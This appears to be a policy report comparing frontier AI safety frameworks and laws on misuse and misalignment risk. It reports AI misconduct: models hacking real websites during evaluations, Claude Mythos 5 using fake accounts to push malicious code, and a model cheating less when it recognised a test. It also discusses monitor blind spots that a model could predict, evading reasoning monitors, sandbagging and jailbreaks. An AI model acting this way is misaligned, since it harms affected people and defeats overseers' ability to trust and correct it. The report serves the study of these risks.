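Persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in 2023, is on neither list. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

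### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI said that it needed a broader approach than the current framework, and Axios reported that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. The rewrite was still under way on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

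OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, though it has published several related documents. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from 16 September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports of unexpected or concerning conduct. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

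OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage instead of by type of harm. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against both misuse and misalignment once customers have access.

Most of what OpenAI has added since August is about misalignment, so a reader who looks only at its April 2025 thresholds would underestimate how much the company now says about that risk. But the additions are not new thresholds, and a rule in a blog post is easier to change quietly than one in a framework with a published change log.

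### Automated AI research

All three companies list automated AI research, and their definitions are comparable. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts an observed or expected doubling in the pace of AI progress, relative to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly to the research, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

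Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, which together make AI training 3 × 3 = 9 times more effective. At double the pace, training would become 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective in a year, because each year's gains multiply the last.

OpenAI sets its Critical threshold much higher. One way to meet it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. If the pace lasted a year, and normal progress were ninefold a year as in Anthropic's example, training would become 9⁵, or about 59,000, times more effective. The other way is to build an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. OpenAI's High threshold is far lower, and a model reaches it when its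 effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

Google DeepMind does not specify a multiple for how much AI progress must speed up. Its lower critical level requires that people have used the model to accelerate AI development and that progress has become substantially faster than in the past. The higher level requires a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at comparable cost.

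If AI doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, DeepMind probably would have crossed its lower one, and OpenAI would still be well short of Critical. The three also classify the risk differently. DeepMind groups it with misalignment, Anthropic explicitly treats it as a mixture, and OpenAI describes it as a threat to human control but at the High threshold requires only security controls, such as protecting the weights. None is plainly wrong, because faster research could give a thief better tools and a misaligned model better successors, and it leaves less time to deal with either.

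### Other developers

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, divided its August 2025 framework into malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, it used a benchmark called MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, and set the acceptable rate of dishonesty at less than half. This is a rare example of a numerical threshold for propensity. It is also an undemanding one, and a model that answers honestly on a benchmark might still misbehave when it has real work to do.

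Chinese frameworks differ in how they treat loss of control. The open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues leaves it out, while Shanghai AI Laboratory divides it into several risks. The laboratory's July 2025 technical report assessed models in seven areas. Three were mostly about misuse: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation. The other four were uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. This is one of the few lists with more headings for misalignment than for misuse.

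### What the laws cover

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
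- evade the control of its developer or user.

Helping with a weapon is usually misuse, and evading control is misalignment. The item about unsupervised conduct fits neither category, because it depends on whether anyone was supervising the model, not on who wanted the harm. An agent that breaks into a bank unsupervised counts whether a criminal told it to or it decided to on its own, but the same attack may fall outside the definition if a criminal directs each step. Companies take nearly the opposite approach to cyber risk, worrying mainly about how much a model helps a human attacker.

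The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 similarly separated weapons from crimes committed without meaningful human intervention. Its threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Following the code is one way for a company to show it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. The code gives misalignment its own category, loss of control, and unlike California's SB 53, it doesn't require a particular crime or number of deaths for that risk to count. It also includes manipulation, which SB 53 does not list.

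OpenAI wrote the list of risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to satisfy both California and the EU. The list uses the code's four categories and a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The dollar threshold is hundreds of times lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The company now has two official lists that cover many of the same risks but divide them differently.

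Biology and cyber change little between the two documents, and the upper tiers in the legal document largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds. But self-improvement becomes part of loss of control, and manipulation returns as a separate category. Manipulation has no tiers because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing before release.

OpenAI sets tiers for loss of control, although it calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. At tier 1, a model can complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting. At tier 2, it roughly matches an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. At tier 3, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.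 All three tiers describe what a model can do, so a model that would never try to escape human control could still reach tier 3.

OpenAI also defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It took these crimes from California's law, which covers such conduct whether or not a person set the model going. As a result, some misuse counts as loss of control, the category that seems most clearly to be about misalignment.

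The legal document applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, but "in some cases" it also covers internal use, for the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to address that risk when they use their own models. California therefore recognises that misalignment can cause harm before release, but it is less clear whether the EU's rules cover such harm.

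### Testing before release in the EU

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. On a plain reading, this exempts most of the period in which a developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and first learns how it behaves. The exemption leaves out little misuse risk, because customers can't misuse a model they don't have yet. But a misaligned model can do harm before release, as soon as it has tools and a way out of its test environment, as OpenAI and Anthropic both found in 2026.

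There are good arguments against such a broad reading. The same act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. If everything before release were exempt, including the word "development" would have little effect. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator could argue that a test met that description once the model reached somebody else's computers.

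A developer could respond to both points. It could argue that the duty covers how a model was developed but begins only when the model goes on the market, so a model that never does creates no duty. It could also argue that real-world testing means testing planned to take place outside the laboratory, and that applying the term to a model that escapes from an isolated environment during a laboratory test would stretch it.

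Internal use raises a separate problem, since a company may use a model for its own research for months without selling it. The preamble to the act suggests that a model counts as on the market when the company builds it into a product. The exception is for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exception may or may not cover an AI system that writes its developer's training code, because the system's work might be essential to the next product even though no customer deals with it.

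The developer's reading probably fits the wording of the exemption better, while the regulator's fits the purpose of the systemic-risk rules better. If the developer's reading prevails, the EU's rules will name loss of control as one of four main risks but exclude much of the period when loss of control is most likely to begin.

### Counting the categories

A count can show whether a company has any formal trigger for a given harm. Anthropic's policy, for example, has none for cyberattack. A count can also reveal changes worth investigating, such as OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework.

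Counting categories is a poor way to measure priority, because the result depends on how finely a company divides each risk. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and one for misalignment, but it could have written the weapons thresholds as two levels of a single category, as OpenAI does. The count for OpenAI's framework also depends on whether its research categories are included. Of the three tracked categories, one is mainly about misuse, one is mainly about misalignment, and cybersecurity covers both. With the research categories included, four are mainly about misalignment, two are mainly about misuse, and cybersecurity and autonomous replication each cover both.

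Categories also do not carry equal weight. In OpenAI's legal framework, harmful manipulation has no tiers, while cyber offence has three, each with examples. One threshold may lead to a large programme of tests and monitoring, and another to a promise of further research.

The table below sorts the categories by the harm each mainly describes. "Mixed" means the text substantially covers both a person's harmful use and a model's own conduct.

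| Framework or law | Mainly misuse | Mainly misalignment | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Existing chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Automated research |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation | Stealth and situational awareness (tracked level only) | Acceleration of AI research; automation of AI research |
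| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, tracked categories (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry | Self-improvement | Cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, research categories (April 2025) | Nuclear and radiological | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging; undermining safeguards | Autonomous replication |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | CBRN weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | None | Loss of control, including crimes by unsupervised models |
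| EU Code of Practice | CBRN weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Loss of control | None |
| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Evading the control of the developer or user | Cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight |

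## How each risk is assessed and what safeguards follow

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to estimate the remaining risk and choose safeguards to reduce it. For both misuse and misalignment, the estimate is a product of several factors, although companies rarely write it out that way. The factors differ between the two risks, so a test or safeguard that works well for one may do little for the other.

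### Two chains of factors

The expected harm from misuse in a year is roughly:

*people with harmful intent × chance that each one tries × chance that safeguards fail × uplift × harm from a successful attack*

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people with access to a model want to cause mass deaths, and 2 percent of them try in a given year, making 20 attempts. Safeguards fail 5 percent of the time, so on average one attacker gets help. The help raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, an uplift of 1 percentage point, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected added harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year.

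For misalignment, the chain is:

*chance that the model has a harmful disposition × chance that it is able to act on it × chance that it gets an opportunity × chance that nobody catches it in time × harm*

Again with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model is disposed to sabotage its developer, a 20 percent chance that it is capable of doing so, a 50 percent chance that its work gives it an opportunity, and a 20 percent chance that nobody stops it. Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If all four conditions hold, the sabotage eventually leads to 500,000 deaths. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 500,000 = 100 deaths.

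The two answers are equal only because the numbers were chosen to make them so. The risks differ greatly in likelihood and scale. The misuse example is a 1 in 100 chance of 10,000 deaths, while the misalignment example is a 1 in 5,000 chance of 500,000 deaths.

Each safeguard acts on a particular factor. Checking customers' identities reduces the number of people who try to misuse a model, and filters reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. Alignment training is meant to make a harmful disposition less likely, while restricting a model's access reduces its opportunities to cause harm and monitoring makes the model easier to catch. Because the factors multiply, the risk is low if any one of them is close to zero. For example, a model that cannot carry out a hidden plan poses little risk of sabotage, whatever its disposition.

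But the misalignment factors tend to rise together. A more capable model is better at acting on a disposition and harder to catch, and its developer gives it more access because it is more useful. If a new model doubled the three middle factors in the misalignment example, expected deaths would rise from 100 to 800, whereas doubling the uplift in the misuse example would raise them only to 200.

The chains also explain why Google DeepMind lists rivals' models as a factor only when it assesses misuse. DeepMind's model adds less uplift if a rival's model is poorly guarded, but the rival's model does not affect whether DeepMind's model would sabotage the company.

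### Many attackers, one disposition

Misuse attempts come from many people, and their results are partly independent. If a safeguard fails against 5 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. But the developer can learn the failure rate from experience and improve the safeguard.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, goes further and considers biological, chemical and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes when a company keeps control of the model. He expects people to notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happens, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, since the first successful release of a dangerous virus could itself be catastrophic.

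Attackers also share methods. If all 20 used the same published jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), they would succeed or fail together. The average would still be one success, but there would be a 5 percent chance that all 20 succeed. For this reason, part of the weapons assessment in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covers publicly known "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests.

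A model's dispositions are in its weights, which every copy shares. If a model has a 1 percent chance of being disposed to sabotage and a company runs a million copies, there is a 1 percent chance that all million have that disposition and a 99 percent chance that none do. Running more copies therefore doesn't average out the risk. Evidence from earlier models helps only to the extent that the company trained them in a similar way.

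It also helps the developer that the copies have the same weights, because catching one reveals something about all of them. If a monitor catches one sabotage attempt in ten and its misses are random, the chance that 50 attempts by the copies all go unnoticed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. But all 50 could go unnoticed if they fall into the same blind spot.

### When a developer must make its case

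The frameworks require these judgements at different times. DeepMind must approve its misuse safeguards only before external deployment. It must approve its safeguards for misalignment and AI research before high-risk internal deployment as well, because a misaligned model could already do damage at that stage.

DeepMind does not require either approval for further development. This leaves a gap in its handling of misalignment, because models can also act during training and testing. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, began inside an evaluation. DeepMind also ties its full capability assessment to a model's first external deployment. It does lighter checks on intermediate versions and can judge a model's research ability from how much the company's own research has sped up, but a model could be in wide internal use before its full assessment.

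The evidence DeepMind needs to accept a risk depends on the level a model has reached. At the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, it can accept the risk either because its safeguards are good enough or because the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities needed to cause significant harm. At the critical levels for AI research, propensity is only one consideration, and DeepMind also requires a safety case.

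Anthropic's policy allows its first argument about misalignment risk to be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need some combination of restrictions and code review that limit a model's chances to do harm, tests showing that the model cannot commit sabotage unnoticed, monitoring of its internal use, and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage.

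This order is sensible because ability is easier to test than propensity. But Anthropic will depend most on evidence about propensity when its models are best able to fake it. The policy partly accounts for this. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence in their own safety assessments.

The weapons argument doesn't change in this way as models improve. A developer has to show that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. At the higher weapons threshold, it must show this for better-funded attackers. Anthropic expects to meet both standards but doesn't guarantee it. For weapons, it cites "continually adaptive attackers", and for misalignment, it cites models' growing ability to detect and manipulate tests.

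### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic has published three versions of this argument. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) considered possible routes to catastrophe and stated how much reassurance came from the model's abilities, its propensities, the company's chances of detecting trouble, and factors specific to each route. It found strong evidence against harms that would require the model to carry out a long series of steps reliably and unnoticed, and weaker evidence against harms that a single action could cause.

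In February 2026, Anthropic based its argument on four claims. It said that experience with earlier models and the incentives in training made dangerous goals unlikely, and that an alignment assessment had found no such goals. It also said that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment, and that it had limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or to work on long tasks.

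The August version, in Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), is closer to a formal product. It mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it has reason to think exists, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in narrow ones ("context-dependent"). It then breaks each part into the chance that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Eight claims support the estimate:

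1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
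6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody has deliberately engineered is low.

Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims in its argument would fail if claim 1 were false. It has not observed dangerous sabotage, but this is reassuring only if its models are bad at hiding it. The evidence that they are is that, in tests, they do poorly at reasoning without written steps, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at selected moments.

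Claim 3 rests on experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that each of these alone makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining the evidence is reasonable if the sources are fairly independent, but they are less independent than they look, because a model good at hiding its behaviour would weaken both the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment.

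For most internal threats, claim 5 rests on the argument that a model would probably have to make many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that some of them would happen where Anthropic is watching, that its monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then respond. The example of the 50 attempts uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness.

Anthropic's main monitors are older Claude models that review records of internal use after the fact. One examines a quarter of the steps in which a common coding agent might do something consequential. A further stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine alarms. Researchers read roughly 50 of the remaining records a week. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage, so the monitor's misses may not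 be random.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Anthropic's claims one by one. He agrees that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem as reliably as it thinks. In one set of evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check.

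Mowshowitz also objects to claim 7. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or manipulating decisions within major governments, and argues that each is unlikely or manageable. He replies that even if Anthropic shows this for the dangers it has planned for, we learn little about the ones it hasn't thought of. Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, though the February report counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings as a possible cause of sabotage. Mowshowitz considers the definition too narrow, because much of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do.

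He also argues that Anthropic's overall risk rating can't be "very low", because claim 8 already rates engineered misalignment as "low" and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic had written that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it chose "low" because of uncertainty.

Outsiders can check this logic more easily than the evidence behind it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), for example, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal messages, documents and code. The copy described the section as largely faithful but one part as "more reassuring than the full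 record supports". Its criticism is more informative than its approval, because a copy would share any hidden disposition of the original model.

### Anthropic's argument about weapons

For existing chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic relies on safeguards rather than arguing that its best models lack the necessary knowledge. In February, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of knowledge in both fields and that customers used the model widely. Classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations) blocked dangerous exchanges in real time. Anthropic also rewarded outside testers for finding ways past the classifiers, fixed jailbreaks once they were found, and vetted users who needed an exemption.

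The argument about novel weapons was much closer to the one about misalignment. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet give a well-resourced team enough help, and the only measure it listed was continued monitoring of the model's abilities. So the two sides differ partly because of how far models have advanced. While a model can't do something, its developer can argue from that inability for either risk. Once that argument no longer holds, the developer relies on barriers around the model to address misuse, but for misalignment it also needs evidence about the model itself.

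An argument that relies on safeguards fails when the safeguards don't cover everything. According to The Next Web's account of the August report, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging that would have alerted reviewers. The February report did not address these platforms.

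Anthropic could still investigate afterwards because it had the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

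This review gives an upper limit for the harm the gap caused, but it is only as reliable as Sonnet 5's ability to spot a dangerous request. A similar search for misalignment would be less conclusive, because sabotage by a capable model could look like ordinary work. Anthropic also concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought. That affects both arguments, since monitoring for misalignment depends on the same sort of settings and logs.

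### Models that can detect tests

A propensity test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. If a model can detect tests, a good result can be almost uninformative. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a harmful disposition, and that a harmless model always passes the alignment test. If a harmful model would fail 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a harmful disposition to about 0.1 percent. If a harmful model can usually recognise the test and fails only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 0.9 percent.

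Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, but maintains that this only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz replies that the effect is much larger for a dangerous model, the kind the assessments are supposed to detect, because such a model has the most reason to behave well while it is being watched.

An experiment in the August report shows that the concern is realistic. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward even by cheating. The model often cheated on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. When researchers described the same setup as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less and often reasoned that the test called for honest behaviour. Before this training, the description made no significant difference to how often the model cheated.

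When a model behaves better in tests, it can be hard to tell whether it has improved or recognised the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a cyber abilities test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.

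Test awareness is a smaller problem for assessing misuse than for assessing misalignment. A model that suspects a test could hide its knowledge of biology, making its uplift look smaller than it is, or refuse more requests than usual. But developers can train a test copy to try its hardest, and classifiers that run separately from the model don't depend on its cooperation. After release, real attacks also provide evidence about how well the safeguards work.

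### Why protecting the weights serves both sides

In the misuse chain, theft of the weights makes safeguards almost certain to fail. A misaligned model that copied itself out of the company would similarly escape the restrictions and monitoring that keep two factors in the misalignment chain low. DeepMind notes that a stolen model may be used without adequate oversight, so ordinary theft can increase misalignment risk too.

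DeepMind bases its security levels on a scale from RAND, the research institute. DeepMind recommends level 2+ for all three of its critical misuse thresholds, level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for models that can fully automate it. It doesn't recommend a higher level for weapons because the attackers who would gain most from a model's help probably lack the resources to steal one. For cyber, it expects automated defences to limit the damage from a stolen model.

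Safeguards against theft and misalignment overlap only partly, because a thief must first gain access, while a model already works inside the company. Level 2+ may include background checks, identity verification, reviewing training data for tampering, and handling untrusted material in isolated environments. Background checks don't protect against the model, but isolation and restrictions on sending out data can stop either threat. DeepMind notes that RAND didn't design its scale for AI research and misalignment, but uses it as the best reference available.

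### OpenAI's cyber trigger

Stein-Perlman, writing on AI Lab Watch, complained that cybersecurity was the only category in OpenAI's April 2025 framework that clearly triggered safeguards against misalignment. He tentatively thought that internal use of a model rated High in AI self-improvement should trigger them too.

He qualifies the complaint in his footnotes. He found the text too unclear to tell whether OpenAI's "potential" response to long-range autonomy would extend the trigger to the other tracked categories, or whether the cyber trigger applies only to models that can also work autonomously for a long time.

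Cyber ability is a sensible trigger for safeguards that keep a model contained. It is less suitable for safeguards against sabotage, because a model doesn't need to hack anything to deliberately do poor safety research or hide a flaw in code it was asked to write.

Stein-Perlman also worried about what OpenAI would accept as evidence. Safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a developer could show this with any one or more of several claims, some of which relied on the model's behaviour in tests or the record of past models. He pointed out that a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none appeared in testing. If a model misbehaved once in a million tasks, for example, a test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 1 percent chance of catching it, while 100 million tasks in real use would produce about 100 cases.

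OpenAI has since addressed part of the criticism. In November 2026, it described safeguards for internal use that apply even to models that haven't reached a cyber threshold. But better coverage doesn't solve the problem of rare behaviour, because the monitors would still have to recognise it when it happened.

### How much confidence the evidence supports

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a broader objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote the article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers disaster the most likely result of building superintelligent AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dating from 2023 to early 2025.

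Their main complaint is that the companies list dangers and guard against each one without estimating the total risk. None of the frameworks included a process for assigning probabilities, stated how much remaining risk was acceptable, or properly allowed for dangers nobody had thought of. The companies also tended to treat a model's test results as the limit of its abilities. Tests can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but users may later find ways to make it perform better.

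Collman and colleagues compare this with industries such as nuclear power, where engineers assume they have missed something and build in protection against it. Anthropic, for example, had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues think a poorly understood risk should be assigned a wide range of probabilities, and that leaving it out amounts to assuming it is small.

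Anthropic's August report meets some of these objections. It attempts an overall assessment of misalignment risk, has separate terms for undetected misalignment, and discusses whether its list of pathways is complete. But it still expresses the results in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely". As Mowshowitz notes, nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium", so two readers could accept every claim and still disagree about the conclusion.

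The companies can reply that the evidence doesn't yet support anything more precise. DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective judgement because the science is still developing, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Collman and colleagues anticipate a related objection, that critics would dispute any numbers a company published, and answer that inviting such disputes is much of the reason to publish the numbers.

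Publishing numbers would at least show which factor people disagree about. In the invented misalignment example, lowering the chance of a harmful disposition from 1 percent to 0.1 percent reduces expected deaths to 10, while raising it to 10 percent increases them to 1,000.

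## When an obedient model serves a harmful operator

In the misalignment chain, making a model less likely to disobey always reduces expected harm. But better obedience can increase harm when the operator, the person or organisation that sets the model's task and instructions, has harmful aims, because the model will reliably follow those instructions too. DeepMind's definitions don't cover one such case from the earlier grid, an obedient model under a harmful developer.

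### Customers, governments and developers

A harmful operator may be a customer, a government, or the developer's own staff or leaders. These operators differ mainly in how much they control besides the model.

Of the harmful operators, a customer has the least control over the model. To stop a criminal from using a chatbot to write ransomware, the developer can train the model to refuse, filter the conversation and close the account. Nearly all the misuse safeguards in the frameworks are designed for this kind of operator, who has to go through the developer's product.

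Government customers may run a model on classified systems that the developer can't see into. They can also threaten the developer with penalties, and they have a large say in what counts as lawful. A rule that the model may do anything legal therefore limits a government less than it limits a company.

Safeguards designed for outside users are less effective against insiders. Engineers may have access to versions of the model that refuse less, and a chief executive can order changes to the training data, the filters or the monitoring. Closing accounts also does little to stop an insider who controls those closures.

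### Why obedience can help a plotter

Seizing power has usually required many people. A general who wants to take over a capital needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to keep the ministries running and technicians to control the networks. Any of them might refuse or warn somebody.

Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If obedient AI systems can do the work of 95 of them, only five people have to keep quiet, and the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

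A model that refused to take part would restore some of this protection. But unlike 100 people with separate consciences, the copies of a model share one set of weights, so an argument or round of retraining that overcomes one copy's refusal will probably work on the rest.

### The argument that alignment raises misuse risk

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this worry into an argument about AGI, which they define as AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. The argument has five premises:

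1. AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. A misaligned AGI would probably try to do so.
3. An aligned AGI would do what some group of people wants.
4. Someone in that group, or someone who gains control of the AGI, might want to dominate everyone else.
5. Without alignment, that person couldn't get the AGI to carry out the plan.

If all five hold, progress on alignment lowers the risk that AI takes over and raises the risk that a person does.

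The first premise is mostly a matter of definition, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume a system this powerful. One could object that if several rival groups had AGI, none could dominate the others. They reply, correctly, that any of those groups could still try. But the others might be able to stop it, so the argument is most convincing when one group is far ahead. They think the same trade-off might exist for today's weaker systems, with less at stake.

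The second premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to seek power and resources because they would help it achieve that goal. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power may be no more useful than a moderate amount, and that trying to disempower humanity has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that extreme power or resources would probably serve many open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, better than moderate amounts. Another objection is that training might produce situation-specific habits rather than a single goal. They answer that a system this capable would almost certainly be able to plan, and that even habits can lead it to seek power if training rewarded behaviour that gained power.

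They conclude only that this premise is credible. The dilemma depends on it, because if misaligned AGI were harmless, people could avoid this kind of misuse by not aligning it. The misuse half of the argument doesn't depend on the premise.

The third premise leaves open whom the AGI is aligned with. If its goals reflected the interests of everyone who matters morally, there would be nobody outside that group for it to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this, and so deny that alignment implies misuse by definition. Their claim is about current techniques, which can steer a model towards almost any goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. The method works equally well if the raters want something terrible. A little further training can also undo earlier training.

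Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its operators' present goals and keeps them even if the operators change their minds, while a dynamically aligned system changes its goals to match. If a company's well-meaning leaders later decide to seize power, only the dynamically aligned system follows them. But the statically aligned system could become misaligned if the leaders discovered an innocent mistake in its goals, because it wouldn't adopt the correction.

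Some users clearly have bad intentions. The fourth premise is more doubtful for the designers, who might be decent people under tight supervision. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this protection unstable, because a malevolent government or company could take control of the designers. They take more seriously the possibility that the AGI itself would resist misuse. A system with superhuman abilities and a settled goal of preventing misuse should usually succeed. However, training might instil that goal imperfectly, and few customers want an assistant that refuses to do what they ask. Safety researchers also often want models to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them, but this also allows people to repurpose them.

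The fifth premise is the weakest when the harm takes only one step. A partly aligned system might be too unreliable for a long campaign to seize power but still obey one catastrophic request. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge this and call it possibly the worst of both worlds, because partial alignment could enable misuse without preventing an AI takeover.

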